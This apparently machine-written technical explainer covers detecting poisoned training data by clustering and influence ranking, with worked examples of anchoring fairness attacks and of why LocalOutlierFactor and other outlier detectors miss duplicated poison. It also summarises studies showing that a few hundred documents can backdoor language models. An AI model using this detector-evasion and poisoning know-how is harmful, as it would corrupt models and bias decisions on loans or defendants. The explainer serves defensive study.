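# Detecting poisoned training points by clustering the data and ranking clusters by estimated influence

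## Poisoned training data and the task of finding it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine learning model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning more broadly as any adversarial attack during the training stage. It traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In another early attack, the attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail, and spam filters that trained on it began to block legitimate mail.

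The obvious defence is to find the bad examples and remove them before training. Most detection methods assume that poisoned examples look different from ordinary ones, and NIST notes that these methods work less well against stealthy attacks. An alternative is to judge examples by their effect on the model. In *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tried this in a short experiment with GOPHER, their system for tracing a model's unfairness to parts of its training data.

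### Poisoned points and the attacker's aims

A training set consists of n points. Each point z = (x, y) has features x, such as a loan applicant's age and credit history, and a label y, such as good or bad credit risk. A point is poisoned if an attacker added or altered it to change the trained model, and clean if the attacker did not touch it. Poisoned points may look ordinary, and a clean point may be mislabeled by mistake.

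Papers measure the amount of poison in different ways. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) defines the poisoned fraction ε as the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. With 800 clean points and ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 80 points, which are 80/880, or about 9.1%, of the whole set. In general, the poisoned share of the whole set is ε/(1 + ε), so half of the training data is poisoned when ε = 1.

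Attackers have several aims. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, calls an attack indiscriminate if it tries to raise the model's error on test inputs in general. In its example, poisoned points rotate a street-sign classifier's boundary between two classes, and the classifier starts to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. These attacks are usually easy to notice because accuracy and other routine performance measures fall sharply.

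A targeted attack tries to cause wrong predictions on a few chosen inputs, sometimes only one. A backdoor attack teaches the model to assign the attacker's chosen label to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Neither attack noticeably changes overall accuracy, because a few wrong predictions barely move the average and ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

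The attacker's aim most relevant to the GOPHER experiment is unfairness, which means making a model treat two demographic groups differently. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this to discredit a government agency by making its model appear to discriminate, or to profit from biased decisions on credit and loans.

### How few points are enough

The number of poisoned points an attack needs depends on its aim and can be very small. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents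 but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Backdoors are harder to plant when the hidden behaviour is more complex and has to survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 2,500 poisoned documents produced such a behaviour on only 1.4% of test prompts, in a single run.

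In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that, for these simpler models, one poisoned point can plant a backdoor with high probability, even if the attacker has seen none of the clean points. The attacker does need to know some general facts, including the size of the training set and a bound on how large the inputs can be. The paper leaves open whether the point would escape detection. Its theorem for linear classifiers requires the poisoned point to lie further from the origin as the training set grows, which could make it conspicuous, although much shorter distances were enough in the experiments. An anchoring attack places poisoned points on or near chosen clean ones, so it does not create such an extreme point for a detector to find.

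### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Estimating a point's effect on a model requires some calculus. A model has a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. In logistic regression, the default model in the GOPHER experiments, there is roughly one parameter per feature, and the model converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits the point z. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Training chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss:

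ℒ(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

θ* = the value of θ at which ℒ(θ) is smallest

Clean and poisoned points enter this average with the same weight, 1/n, and that is why poisoning works at all.

The gradient, ∇ℒ(θ), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the average loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. At θ* every slope is zero, since otherwise a small change in that parameter would lower the loss further. The gradients of the individual points are generally not zero there, but they add up to zero.

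The Hessian, H = ∇²ℒ(θ), is a square table of second derivatives. The entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope for parameter j changes as parameter k changes, so the table describes how the loss curves around a given θ. A model with 20 parameters has a Hessian with 400 entries, and one with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion, which is one reason the calculation gets difficult for large neural networks.

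For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, its training points are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss is L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ* = 3. The gradient of each point's loss is θ − z, so at θ = 3 the gradients are 2, 1 and −3, which add up to zero. The Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss, is 1. If the defender removes the point 6, the remaining gradients no longer cancel and the minimum moves to 1.5. The minimum moves farther when the leftover gradient is larger or the curvature is smaller.

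Turning leftover gradients into a predicted movement requires multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian, so the inverse must exist. Pradhan and colleagues assume that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at most one lowest point. They infer that the Hessian is positive-definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, and a positive-definite matrix always has an inverse. Strict convexity does not quite guarantee a positive-definite Hessian, since the function θ⁴ is strictly convex but has zero curvature at its minimum. Adding a squared penalty on the parameters to a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, does guarantee one. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

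### Statistical parity difference

The damage from a fairness attack also needs a number. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two demographic groups in the rate of favourable predictions:

SPD = Pr(favourable prediction | advantaged group) − Pr(favourable prediction | disadvantaged group)

Suppose a model assesses 100 men and 100 women for loans, and approves 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The difference in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. After a poisoning attack, the retrained model approves 70 men and 35 women, and the difference rises to 0.35. The model approves 105 people both times, so monitoring only the overall approval rate would not reveal the attack.

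Mehrabi and colleagues take the absolute value of the gap, while Pradhan and colleagues keep the sign. If the model approves 45 men and 55 women after a defender removes data, the signed difference is −0.10, so the repair has overshot and the model now favours women. The absolute value, 0.10, would look like a plain improvement on 0.35. Neither version accounts for who would have repaid the loan, so a gap alone does not prove that anyone has tampered with the data.

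The target function is the number whose change a defender wants to estimate. It may be the statistical parity difference or the average loss, measured on data held out of training.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of poisoned points that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged points that are poisoned. If 50 of 1,000 training points are poisoned and a detector flags 80 points, 40 of them poisoned, its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its precision is 40/80, or 50%. If the defender deletes everything flagged, 10 poisoned points stay in the data and 40 clean ones are lost.

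Recall is hard to interpret without the number of flagged points. A detector that flags all 1,000 points has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. One that flags 300 points at random will on average catch 15 of the 50 poisoned points, for a recall of 30% and a precision of 5%. This matters particularly for a detector that flags whole clusters, because it can reach a high recall just by flagging large ones.

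The recall a filter needs depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker adds. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents succeeded and 100 failed, so a filter with 60% recall would have cut the 250 to the 100 that failed. An attacker who expected the filter could add 2,500 documents, and the defender would then need 96% recall to leave only 100.

### What the defender has and what the defender lacks

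Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate set of clean validation data, control over the training procedure, and the model's parameters. The method tried with GOPHER relies on the training data, the trained model's parameters, and held-out data for measuring the target function.

Of these, the held-out data are the hardest to secure. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reviews image-classification defences that compare suspect data with a verified clean set, and finds that they assume access to 100 to 10,000 verified images. Verification is slow and unreliable. In a study it cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images in which the attacker had altered the features but left the labels correct. The same study tested five defences and found that poisoning less than 1% of the supposedly clean set made their performance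 collapse.

An influence-based method uses its held-out data to measure the model's behaviour rather than as a sample of clean data, so those figures do not carry over directly. The measurement can still be wrong, because a defender who randomly splits a contaminated collection into training and held-out sets should expect about the same share of poison in both. Mehrabi and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments because they add poisoned points only to the training set.

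The defender usually lacks knowledge of the attack. In Han and colleagues' setting, the defender does not know how many points are poisoned or what the attacker's goal and method are. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a paper on poisoned data for language models, distinguishes a "basic" defender, who looks for poisoning without knowing its mechanism or target, from an "oracle" defender, who knows both. One filter in that paper compares word frequencies in the suspect data with those in a reference set. The basic defender has to use a general-purpose reference, while the oracle defender has a clean version of the poisoned dataset. A result obtained with oracle knowledge is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a defender should expect in practice.

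A defender using an influence-based method who does not know the poisoned fraction can rank suspect data but does not know where in the ranking to stop. If the attacker's aim is also unknown, the defender must guess which target function to use. A backdoor may leave both the average loss and the statistical parity difference on clean held-out data almost unchanged.

The method has four steps. First, the defender divides the training data into clusters of similar points. Pradhan and colleagues used two standard algorithms for this, k-means and Gaussian mixture models. Second, the defender estimates each cluster's group influence, which is the change in the target function if all of the cluster's points were removed together. The estimate is calculated from the gradients and the Hessian, without retraining, and its second-order form includes a correction for interactions between the group's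 points. Third, the defender ranks the clusters from largest to smallest estimated influence. In the GOPHER test, this ranking put almost 70% of the poisoned points in the top two clusters. Finally, the defender inspects the clusters from the top down, and can retrain the model without a suspect cluster to check whether the target function changes as estimated.

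## The anchoring attack, which copies ordinary training points

The poisoned points in the GOPHER test came from anchoring attacks, which Mehrabi and colleagues designed to make a classifier less fair. The attacker picks a clean point and adds new points on or near it that have the same demographic group but the opposite label. For example, the attacker might pick a man labeled bad-risk and add men with the same age, income and credit history labeled good-risk, then pick a woman labeled good-risk and add similar women labeled bad-risk. A model trained on the combined data tends to approve more men and fewer women.

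The attacker needs the training data, including everyone's group and label, but no gradients. Because anchoring doesn't compute gradients, it is much faster than attacks that improve each poisoned point in many small steps.

### Choosing targets and adding points

In the following steps, +1 is the favourable label and −1 the unfavourable one.

1. The attacker chooses two clean targets: a member of the advantaged group with label −1, and a member of the disadvantaged group with label +1.
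2. Within a distance τ of the advantaged target, the attacker adds advantaged points with label +1. Within the same distance of the disadvantaged target, the attacker adds disadvantaged points with label −1.
3. If an anomaly detector would reject an added point, the attacker moves it to the nearest position that the detector would accept.
4. The attacker trains a model on the clean and poisoned points together, then starts again with a fresh poisoned set.

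The number of points the attacker adds with each label depends on how common the opposite label is in the clean data. Suppose 240 of 800 clean points have label +1 and 560 have label −1. At a poisoned fraction of ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 56 points with label +1 and 24 with label −1. At ε = 1, the attacker adds 560 and 240, so the full training set contains 800 points with each label.

All of these points sit around two targets. The design follows *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which showed that poison at two distinct points can raise the test error of two-class logistic regression as much as poison spread over many.

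Logistic regression also shows how the copies change the model. Write y = 1 for the favourable label and y = 0 for the unfavourable one, and let p be the model's predicted probability of the favourable label. The gradient of the loss at a point with features x is then (p − y)x. At the advantaged target, the clean point contributes px and k copies contribute k(p − 1)x. These contributions cancel when

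p = k/(k + 1)

With one copy, this value is 0.5, and the data at that spot no longer favour either label. With 56 copies it is 0.98. The rest of the training data also affect the parameters, so the trained model may not predict exactly this value. Every prediction depends on the same parameters, so raising the probability at the target usually also raises it for people with similar features.

The datasets that Mehrabi and colleagues used include gender as a feature. Among the poisoned points, gender predicts the label perfectly, because every advantaged point has label +1 and every disadvantaged point has label −1. The copies therefore also push the model to rely on gender directly.

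Random anchoring chooses each target uniformly at random from the eligible points. Non-random anchoring chooses the most "popular" eligible point, meaning the one with the most other points within a distance σ that share its group and label. A target in a crowded region should affect more people, but Mehrabi and colleagues warn that the attacker may need more poisoned points to move the boundary there.

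### Why the added points look ordinary

In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues set τ to zero, so each poisoned point starts with the same features as its clean target. A detector that uses only the features cannot distinguish the copies from the original. The copies are also one another's nearest neighbours, so density scores such as LocalOutlierFactor do not flag them.

A defender can look for exact copies by searching for rows with identical features and conflicting labels. In German Credit, which has 20 attributes per person, 56 identical rows would be conspicuous. Copies would be harder to distinguish from real rows in the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, because Mehrabi and colleagues used only eight features, mostly categories and counts, and many real defendants probably share the same values. An attacker can also evade an exact search by making τ slightly larger than zero.

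The third step of the attack moves points to where a detector would accept them, which protects against a different kind of check. Koh and colleagues describe a defender who fits an anomaly detector to the combined clean and poisoned data, scores each point and discards, for example, the most anomalous 5% of each class. The positions that pass form the feasible set. Their detectors include L2, which scores a point by its distance from the centroid, or average position, of its class, and slab, which measures that distance only along the line joining the two class centroids. The example commands in Mehrabi and colleagues' published code use the slab detector.

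The poison can shift the centroid that the detector uses as its reference point. In the example above, 56 of the 296 points labelled +1 are copies, so the centroid of that class moves about a fifth of the way towards them.

Even so, the feasible set may exclude some exact copies. The detector compares each point with others that have the same label, and a copy has the opposite label to its target. If the target is a man whose finances are typical of bad risks, his copy is labelled a good risk and may be far from the average good risk. The attacker then has to move the copies, so their features no longer match the man's. To do this, the attacker must know which detector the defender uses, because passing one detector does not guarantee passing another. Koh and colleagues deliberately assume a well-informed attacker because they want defences that hold up even against one.

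### The attacks used for comparison

Mehrabi and colleagues also designed an influence attack on fairness. It begins with copies of two clean points, one from the advantaged group with label +1 and one from the disadvantaged group with label −1. The attacker keeps those labels and moves the copies in small steps to increase an adversarial loss:

L_adv = ℓ_acc + λ · ℓ_fairness

ℓ_fairness = (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ)

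Here ℓ_acc is the model's ordinary loss, zᵢ is a number encoding person i's group, z̄ is the average of those numbers, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary. If z is larger for the advantaged group and d is positive on the favourable side, ℓ_fairness rises as predictions become more favourable for advantaged people and less favourable for disadvantaged people. The weight λ balances harm to fairness against harm to accuracy, and the main experiments used λ = 1.

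The attacker chooses each step by using the inverse of the Hessian to estimate how moving a poisoned point would change the trained model. After each step, the attacker moves the copies back into the feasible set. A defender can use much the same inverse-Hessian calculation to look for poison.

The accuracy attack in the comparison is the influence attack of Koh and colleagues, which uses the same method without the fairness term. They developed it alongside two other attacks meant to evade detectors. By adding 3% poisoned data, their attacks raised a spam filter's test error from 3% to 24% despite the detectors.

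The remaining rival attack comes from *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020). Its loss treats the favourable label as correct for every disadvantaged person and the unfavourable label as correct for every advantaged person. An attacker who maximises this loss pushes the model towards the opposite predictions. In the original version, the attacker adjusts one point at a time and only has to keep each feature within upper and lower bounds.

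Solans and colleagues recommend starting from a random existing point with its label flipped, because the gradient is close to zero around points the model classifies correctly. Random anchoring with τ = 0 starts in nearly the same place, but the attacker chooses the groups deliberately and makes many copies instead of searching for a better position.

Mehrabi and colleagues put the loss from the Solans attack into the influence attack of Koh and colleagues, which they considered a strong way to maximise a loss. They did not run the original Solans attack, so their comparison tests its loss more than the published attack.

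### Results on three datasets

The experiments used gender as the sensitive attribute and split each dataset into 80% training and 20% test data. For German Credit, the task was to predict good or bad credit risk; for COMPAS, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years; and for Drug Consumption, whether a person had ever used cocaine. The poisoned fractions ranged from small values such as 0.1 to 1.

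Mehrabi and colleagues measured test error, statistical parity difference and equality of opportunity difference. The last is the gap between the groups in true positive rate, the share of people with a favourable true label who also get a favourable prediction.

The accuracy attack raised test error strongly but had little effect on the fairness measures. The influence attack on fairness harmed fairness most, and its effect grew with λ, especially at ε = 1. Anchoring damaged fairness more than the Solans loss did in most cases and usually affected accuracy less, although Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that it can harm accuracy more. The paper presents these results in graphs without a table of values, so the ranking of the attacks is clearer than the size of the differences.

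The influence attacks also had an advantage in this comparison because their formulas maximise a loss on the same test data used to score them. Anchoring places its points without using the test data.

Attempts to reproduce the paper had mixed results. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the published code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. They also found that changing the rule for when to stop the attack changed its effectiveness. In a separate study with the same title, Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022) confirmed most of the claims and published extensive corrections for the rest. They report in their conference poster that both the anchoring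 attack and the influence attack on fairness harmed fairness more than earlier attacks did.

### Anchoring as a baseline in later work

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, give the numbers that the original graphs lack. They ran both anchoring attacks on the same three datasets against logistic regression, Gaussian naive Bayes, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. For each attack they generated 100 candidate poisoned datasets, then chose either the one that gave the most accurate model, which suits an attacker who wants to avoid notice, or the one that gave the most unfair model.

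The table shows the results for logistic regression, GOPHER's default model, at ε = 1. Each cell gives the change in statistical parity difference, followed by the change in accuracy.

| Attack | German Credit | Drug Consumption | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, most accurate candidate | −0.013 / +0.025 | +0.184 / −0.057 | +0.155 / −0.003 |
| Random anchoring, most unfair candidate | +0.372 / −0.065 | +0.385 / −0.145 | +0.608 / −0.134 |
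| Non-random anchoring, either rule | +0.030 / +0.010 | +0.218 / −0.088 | +0.195 / −0.028 |
| Proportional Fairness Attack | +0.782 / −0.235 | +0.787 / −0.244 | +0.768 / −0.281 |

The attack's effect depends heavily on the choice of target. On German Credit, random anchoring either left the gap almost unchanged or widened it by 37 percentage points, depending on which candidate the attacker kept. Non-random anchoring gave identical results under both rules for choosing a candidate, presumably because it picks the same popular targets every time. On all three datasets, it was also weaker than random anchoring when the attacker kept the most unfair candidate, so the most popular targets are not reliably the most damaging.

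Anchoring barely worked on decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. Across those models, both attacks and both selection rules, the change in statistical parity difference ranged from −0.142 to +0.044, and in many cases the poisoned model was fairer by this measure than the clean one. This is probably because the copied points can affect only nearby predictions in these models, while in logistic regression they change weights that affect every prediction. Results were less clear on a second measure, which takes the gaps between the two groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate and reports the larger. For the decision tree on German Credit, random anchoring with the most unfair candidate increased this second measure by 0.214 while slightly narrowing the statistical parity difference.

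Chan and Tong designed the Proportional Fairness Attack in the last row. The attacker trains a substitute model and finds advantaged people for whom it predicts an unfavourable outcome, or disadvantaged people for whom it predicts a favourable one. The attacker then adds copies of some of them, labelling the advantaged favourably and the disadvantaged unfavourably, and repeats the process in batches.

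This attack widened the gap much more than anchoring did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Chan and Tong describe its effect on accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or slightly worse. But for logistic regression at ε = 1, it lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 percentage points, compared with 7 to 15 for random anchoring with the most unfair candidate. A defender who tracks accuracy would probably notice a drop of that size. The setting is also extreme, since few attackers could supply half of a training set. Koh and colleagues limited their own attacks to 3% added poison for that reason.

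Anchoring also did worse than newer attacks at lower levels of poison. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023) attacked four methods meant to make a model's internal representation of people fair across groups. On COMPAS and Drug Consumption, with poison making up at most 15% of the training samples, the paper's attacks outperformed the anchoring baselines by a wide margin.

However, an attack that uses ordinary features can still be strong. Chan and Tong also tried generating artificial feature values for their poisoned points, but copying real people generally produced more unfairness. Their attack can copy many different people, so the copies need not form the two large groups that anchoring leaves in the data.

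## Why LocalOutlierFactor does not flag the copies

LocalOutlierFactor (LOF) flags points that lie in sparser regions than their neighbours do. In an anchoring attack, the poisoned points lie on or near a clean point and close to one another, so they are usually in dense regions. When Pradhan and colleagues ran LOF on anchoring attacks, it flagged none of the poisoned points.

### How LOF works

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the score for data whose density varies. One of its examples has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. The stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the points in the loose cluster are to one another, so a rule based on a single fixed distance cannot flag it without also flagging the loose cluster. LOF avoids this by comparing each point only with its own neighbours.

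The user chooses a number of neighbours, k, and the calculation has four steps.

1. The k-distance of a point p is the distance from p to its k-th nearest other point. The neighbours of p are all the points within that distance, so p can have more than k neighbours if there are ties.
2. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the ordinary distance d(p, o) or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger. This smooths out chance differences between points that are very close together.

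   reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}

3. The local reachability density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance.

   lrd(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the neighbours o of p)

4. The LOF score is the average density of p's neighbours divided by the density of p.

   LOF(p) = (average of lrd(o) over the neighbours o of p) / lrd(p)

A score near 1 means that p's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours, and a much higher score means that p is isolated. The usual implementation is *LocalOutlierFactor* in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. By default it uses 20 neighbours and flags points that score above 1.5. The user can instead choose what share of the points to flag.

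### A worked example

Suppose the clean points are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and an attacker adds a copy of the point at 2. Let k be 2.

The copy's nearest neighbour is its target, at distance 0. The points at 1 and 3 tie for second place at distance 1, so the copy has three neighbours and a k-distance of 1. All three neighbours also have a k-distance of 1, so every reachability distance is 1 and the copy's density is 1. The neighbours' densities are 1, 0.75 and 0.75, so the copy's score is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

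The neighbours of the point at 10 are 4 and 3, at distances 6 and 7. Its density is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, while theirs are 0.60 and 0.75. Its score is 0.675 × 6.5, or about 4.39.

| Point | k-distance | Neighbours | Density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.60 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 2 (clean) | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 (copy) | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
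| 3 | 1 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 7 | 3, 4 | 0.15 | 4.39 |

LOF flags the honest point at 10 and gives the poisoned point one of the two lowest scores in the data. The copy also raises the scores of the clean points around it, 0 and 4, from 1.25 to 1.53, just above scikit-learn's cut-off.

scikit-learn keeps exactly k neighbours and drops any other points tied with the kth, so its scores depend on which of the tied points it keeps. In this example, it would give the copy a score of either 0.83 or 1, and the point at 10 a score of either 4.33 or 5.42.

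### Three reasons for the low score

LOF ignores labels, which scikit-learn's `fit` function accepts only for consistency with the library's other tools. An exact copy differs from its target only in its label, so the two get the same score (apart from arbitrary choices between ties), and no cut-off can separate them.

Copies also tend to lie where the data are dense, especially in non-random anchoring. In random anchoring, the attacker may pick an isolated target, and LOF can then flag the copies. If the attacker in the example copies the point at 10 instead of the point at 2, the copy scores 2.5 and LOF flags it, along with the honest target.

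Finally, the copies are one another's neighbours, so an attacker can hide even an extreme outlier by repeating it. The point at 10 would score 4.33 if the attacker had added nothing, but a single copy lowers its score to 2.5. If the attacker adds a second copy, each of the three points at 10 has two neighbours at distance zero, and scikit-learn gives all three a score of 1.

LocalOutlierFactor still does not flag the copies if the attacker has to move them to get past another detector. Copies that start in the same place with the same label all move to the same new position, so they still have one another as neighbours even if they end up in a sparser region.

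### What happens when copies outnumber k

The LOF formula fails when a point has at least k exact duplicates. Its k nearest neighbours are all at distance zero, so its average reachability distance is zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues mention this problem but assume for simplicity that the data contain no duplicates. For data with duplicates, they suggest extending each neighbourhood until it contains k different positions. That would keep the densities finite, but a copy would still have the same score as its target.

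In scikit-learn, a point whose nearest neighbours are all exact copies of it has a density of 10¹⁰ instead of infinity. The duplicates all have this density, so they score 1. Clean points near them score far higher, because their neighbours appear to be billions of times denser than the clean points themselves.

If the attacker adds two copies at 2 in the original example, the three points now at 2 each score 1, with k = 2 and ties included. The clean points at 1 and 3 score about 9 billion, and those at 0 and 4 score about 13 billion. The point at 10, the only real outlier, scores 4.46 because its neighbours are 3 and 4 rather than the duplicates. LOF flags the five clean points that are not at 2 and neither of the copies.

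The same thing can happen at a realistic size, as in the earlier example with 800 clean people, where the attacker adds 56 copies of one person and 24 of another. Both numbers exceed scikit-learn's default of 20 neighbours, so exact copies would all score 1. Any clean person with even one copy among their 20 nearest neighbours would get an enormous score. A defender who deleted the flagged people would remove the clean data closest to the target, which is the data that best counteracts the poison.

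HenriqueProj (2024) reported this behaviour in *Fix LocalOutlierFactor's output for data with duplicated samples* and first proposed that the software automatically raise k to one more than the number of times the most common value occurs. After a review, HenriqueProj dropped the automatic change and kept only a warning that appears when duplicates make the results inaccurate. Scikit-learn added the warning in version 1.6, after Pradhan and colleagues ran their test in 2021.

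Raising k would have removed the absurd scores, but LocalOutlierFactor still would not have flagged the copies. In the example with three points at 2, the proposed rule gives k = 4. The copies then score 0.90, while the clean points at 0 and 4 score 1.66 and are still above the cut-off.

An even larger k helps only if the group of copies is isolated. In one of Breunig and colleagues' examples, a group of 10 points stands out strongly for values of k between 10 and 35, and a group of 35 points begins to stand out at k = 45. The points' neighbourhoods then reach beyond their own group into a larger, denser cluster. But a group of copies inside a dense region has clean neighbours of similar density, so its points can score close to 1 even when k is larger than the number of copies.

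The attacker can also avoid the warning by moving each copy slightly, so that no two are identical. Breunig and colleagues prove a bound on the LOF score of a point whose neighbours, and their neighbours, all belong to one group. If the largest reachability distance in the group is r times the smallest, the point's score lies between 1/r and r. If the largest reachability distance among the shifted copies is at most 1.2 times the smallest, their scores lie between 0.83 and 1.2.

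### The same weakness in other detectors

In 2018, Koh and colleagues showed that coordinated poison defeats many kinds of outlier detector. They tested five, which did not include LOF. Besides the L2 and slab detectors, which measure distances from class centroids, they used these three:

- The k-NN detector discards points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A tight group passes because its members are close together.
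- The SVD detector finds a small number of directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and discards points that lie far outside them. A concentrated group can pull those directions towards itself.
- The loss detector trains a model on all the data and discards the points that the model fits worst.

The loss detector does use labels, since a point's loss depends on its label, but it trains its model on data that includes the poison. As the previous section showed, 56 copies at one spot can push the predicted probability of their label there to about 0.98. Each copy then has a loss of about 0.02, while the honest target has a loss of about 4. The rest of the data would change these numbers, but the detector is more likely to discard the target than the copies.

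The L2 and slab detectors are harder to evade with concentration alone, because a small amount of poison barely moves a class centroid. Koh and colleagues therefore searched for the most damaging positions that would pass these two detectors, and relied on concentration to evade the other three. The defender discarded 5% of each class, more than the 3% of poison the attacker could add.

Their attacks still raised the error of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. With only 1% poison, the influence attack raised the spam filter's error from 3% to 13%. On Dogfish, an image dataset, 3% poison raised the error from 1% to 8%, but the attack had little effect on a classifier that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens.

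The k-NN and SVD detectors contributed almost nothing to the defence against the influence attack, partly because the attack concentrated the poison. An older version of the attack, in which the attacker chose each position separately, could not raise the spam filter's error above 10%. That version also lacked two other improvements, so concentration does not account for the whole difference.

An anchoring attacker needs less information than these attackers had, but still produces the concentrated groups that get past a nearest-neighbour detector.

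### Adding labels to the outlier test

Since LOF misses the copies partly because it does not use labels, a natural repair is to add them. There are at least three simple ways to do this:

- treat the label as another coordinate, so that points with different labels are further apart;
- run a separate LOF detector on the points with each label;
- look at each point's nearest neighbours and flag the point if most of them have the opposite label.

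To compare LOF with the vote, suppose there are clean bad risks at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and clean good risks at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The attacker adds copies at 2 and labels them good risks. The table shows each copy's LOF score with k = 2 and, for the vote with k = 3, how many of the copy's neighbours have the opposite label. In both methods, all points tied for kth nearest count as neighbours, and duplicates get the density that scikit-learn assigns them in LOF.

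| Test | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF without labels | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label as a coordinate, labels 1 apart | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label as a coordinate, labels 10 apart | 5.67 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| Separate detector for each label | 5.67 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| Vote among neighbours | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

The label coordinate works only if the defender gives it enough weight. When the labels are 1 apart, the copy is still close to the bad risks around it and scores 0.94. When they are 10 apart, the copy's nearest neighbours are the distant good risks at 10 and 11, and it scores 5.67. At that point the method gives the same result as a separate detector for each label.

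With enough weight on the labels, all three repairs catch a single copy, but they fail when there are three copies. Each poisoned point then has two neighbours at distance zero with the same label, so LOF at k = 2 misses it, and its label wins a majority vote among three neighbours.

With three copies at 2, the clean bad risk at 2 has three neighbours labelled good. The other four clean bad risks each have three neighbours labelled good and two labelled bad. The vote therefore flags all five clean bad risks and none of the copies.

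The number of copies an attacker needs depends on k. With k = 20, a separate LOF detector for each label gives exact copies a score of 1 once there are 21 of them, because each then has 20 others at distance zero. A majority vote can fail with only 12 copies, since each has 11 others among its 20 neighbours. Both groups of copies in the 800-person example are larger than this.

Separate detectors can also miss a single copy if the classes overlap. Suppose the clean good risks are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 instead. The copy at 2 then lies between two clean points with the same label and scores only 1.27. Such overlap is likely in credit data, since people with similar finances can have different repayment histories.

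### Label-aware distances against Beta Poisoning

Labels are more useful when the defender knows roughly where the poison will be. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) proposes defences against Beta Poisoning, an attack that resembles anchoring in two ways. The attacker blends several examples from one class into new points that look typical of that class, then labels them as the other class. The poisoned points cluster near the mean of the class they imitate.

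Two of the defences measure how far each point with the other label is from the average of the imitated class. The Mean Distance Threshold defence flags every point closer than a chosen distance. The Clustering-Based Defense groups the distances with k-means and flags the points in the group with the smallest distances. Adding more copies does not help the attacker against these defences, because the poisoned points carry the other label and so do not move the average.

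Gulciftci and Gursoy tested the defences with 20% poison on two image classification tasks, separating handwritten fours from sixes in MNIST and aeroplanes from ships in CIFAR-10. The distance threshold achieved perfect precision and recall on both. The clustering defence matched it on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it caught all the poison with 95% precision. The classes overlap more on CIFAR-10, so some clean points also lie close to the average of the other class.

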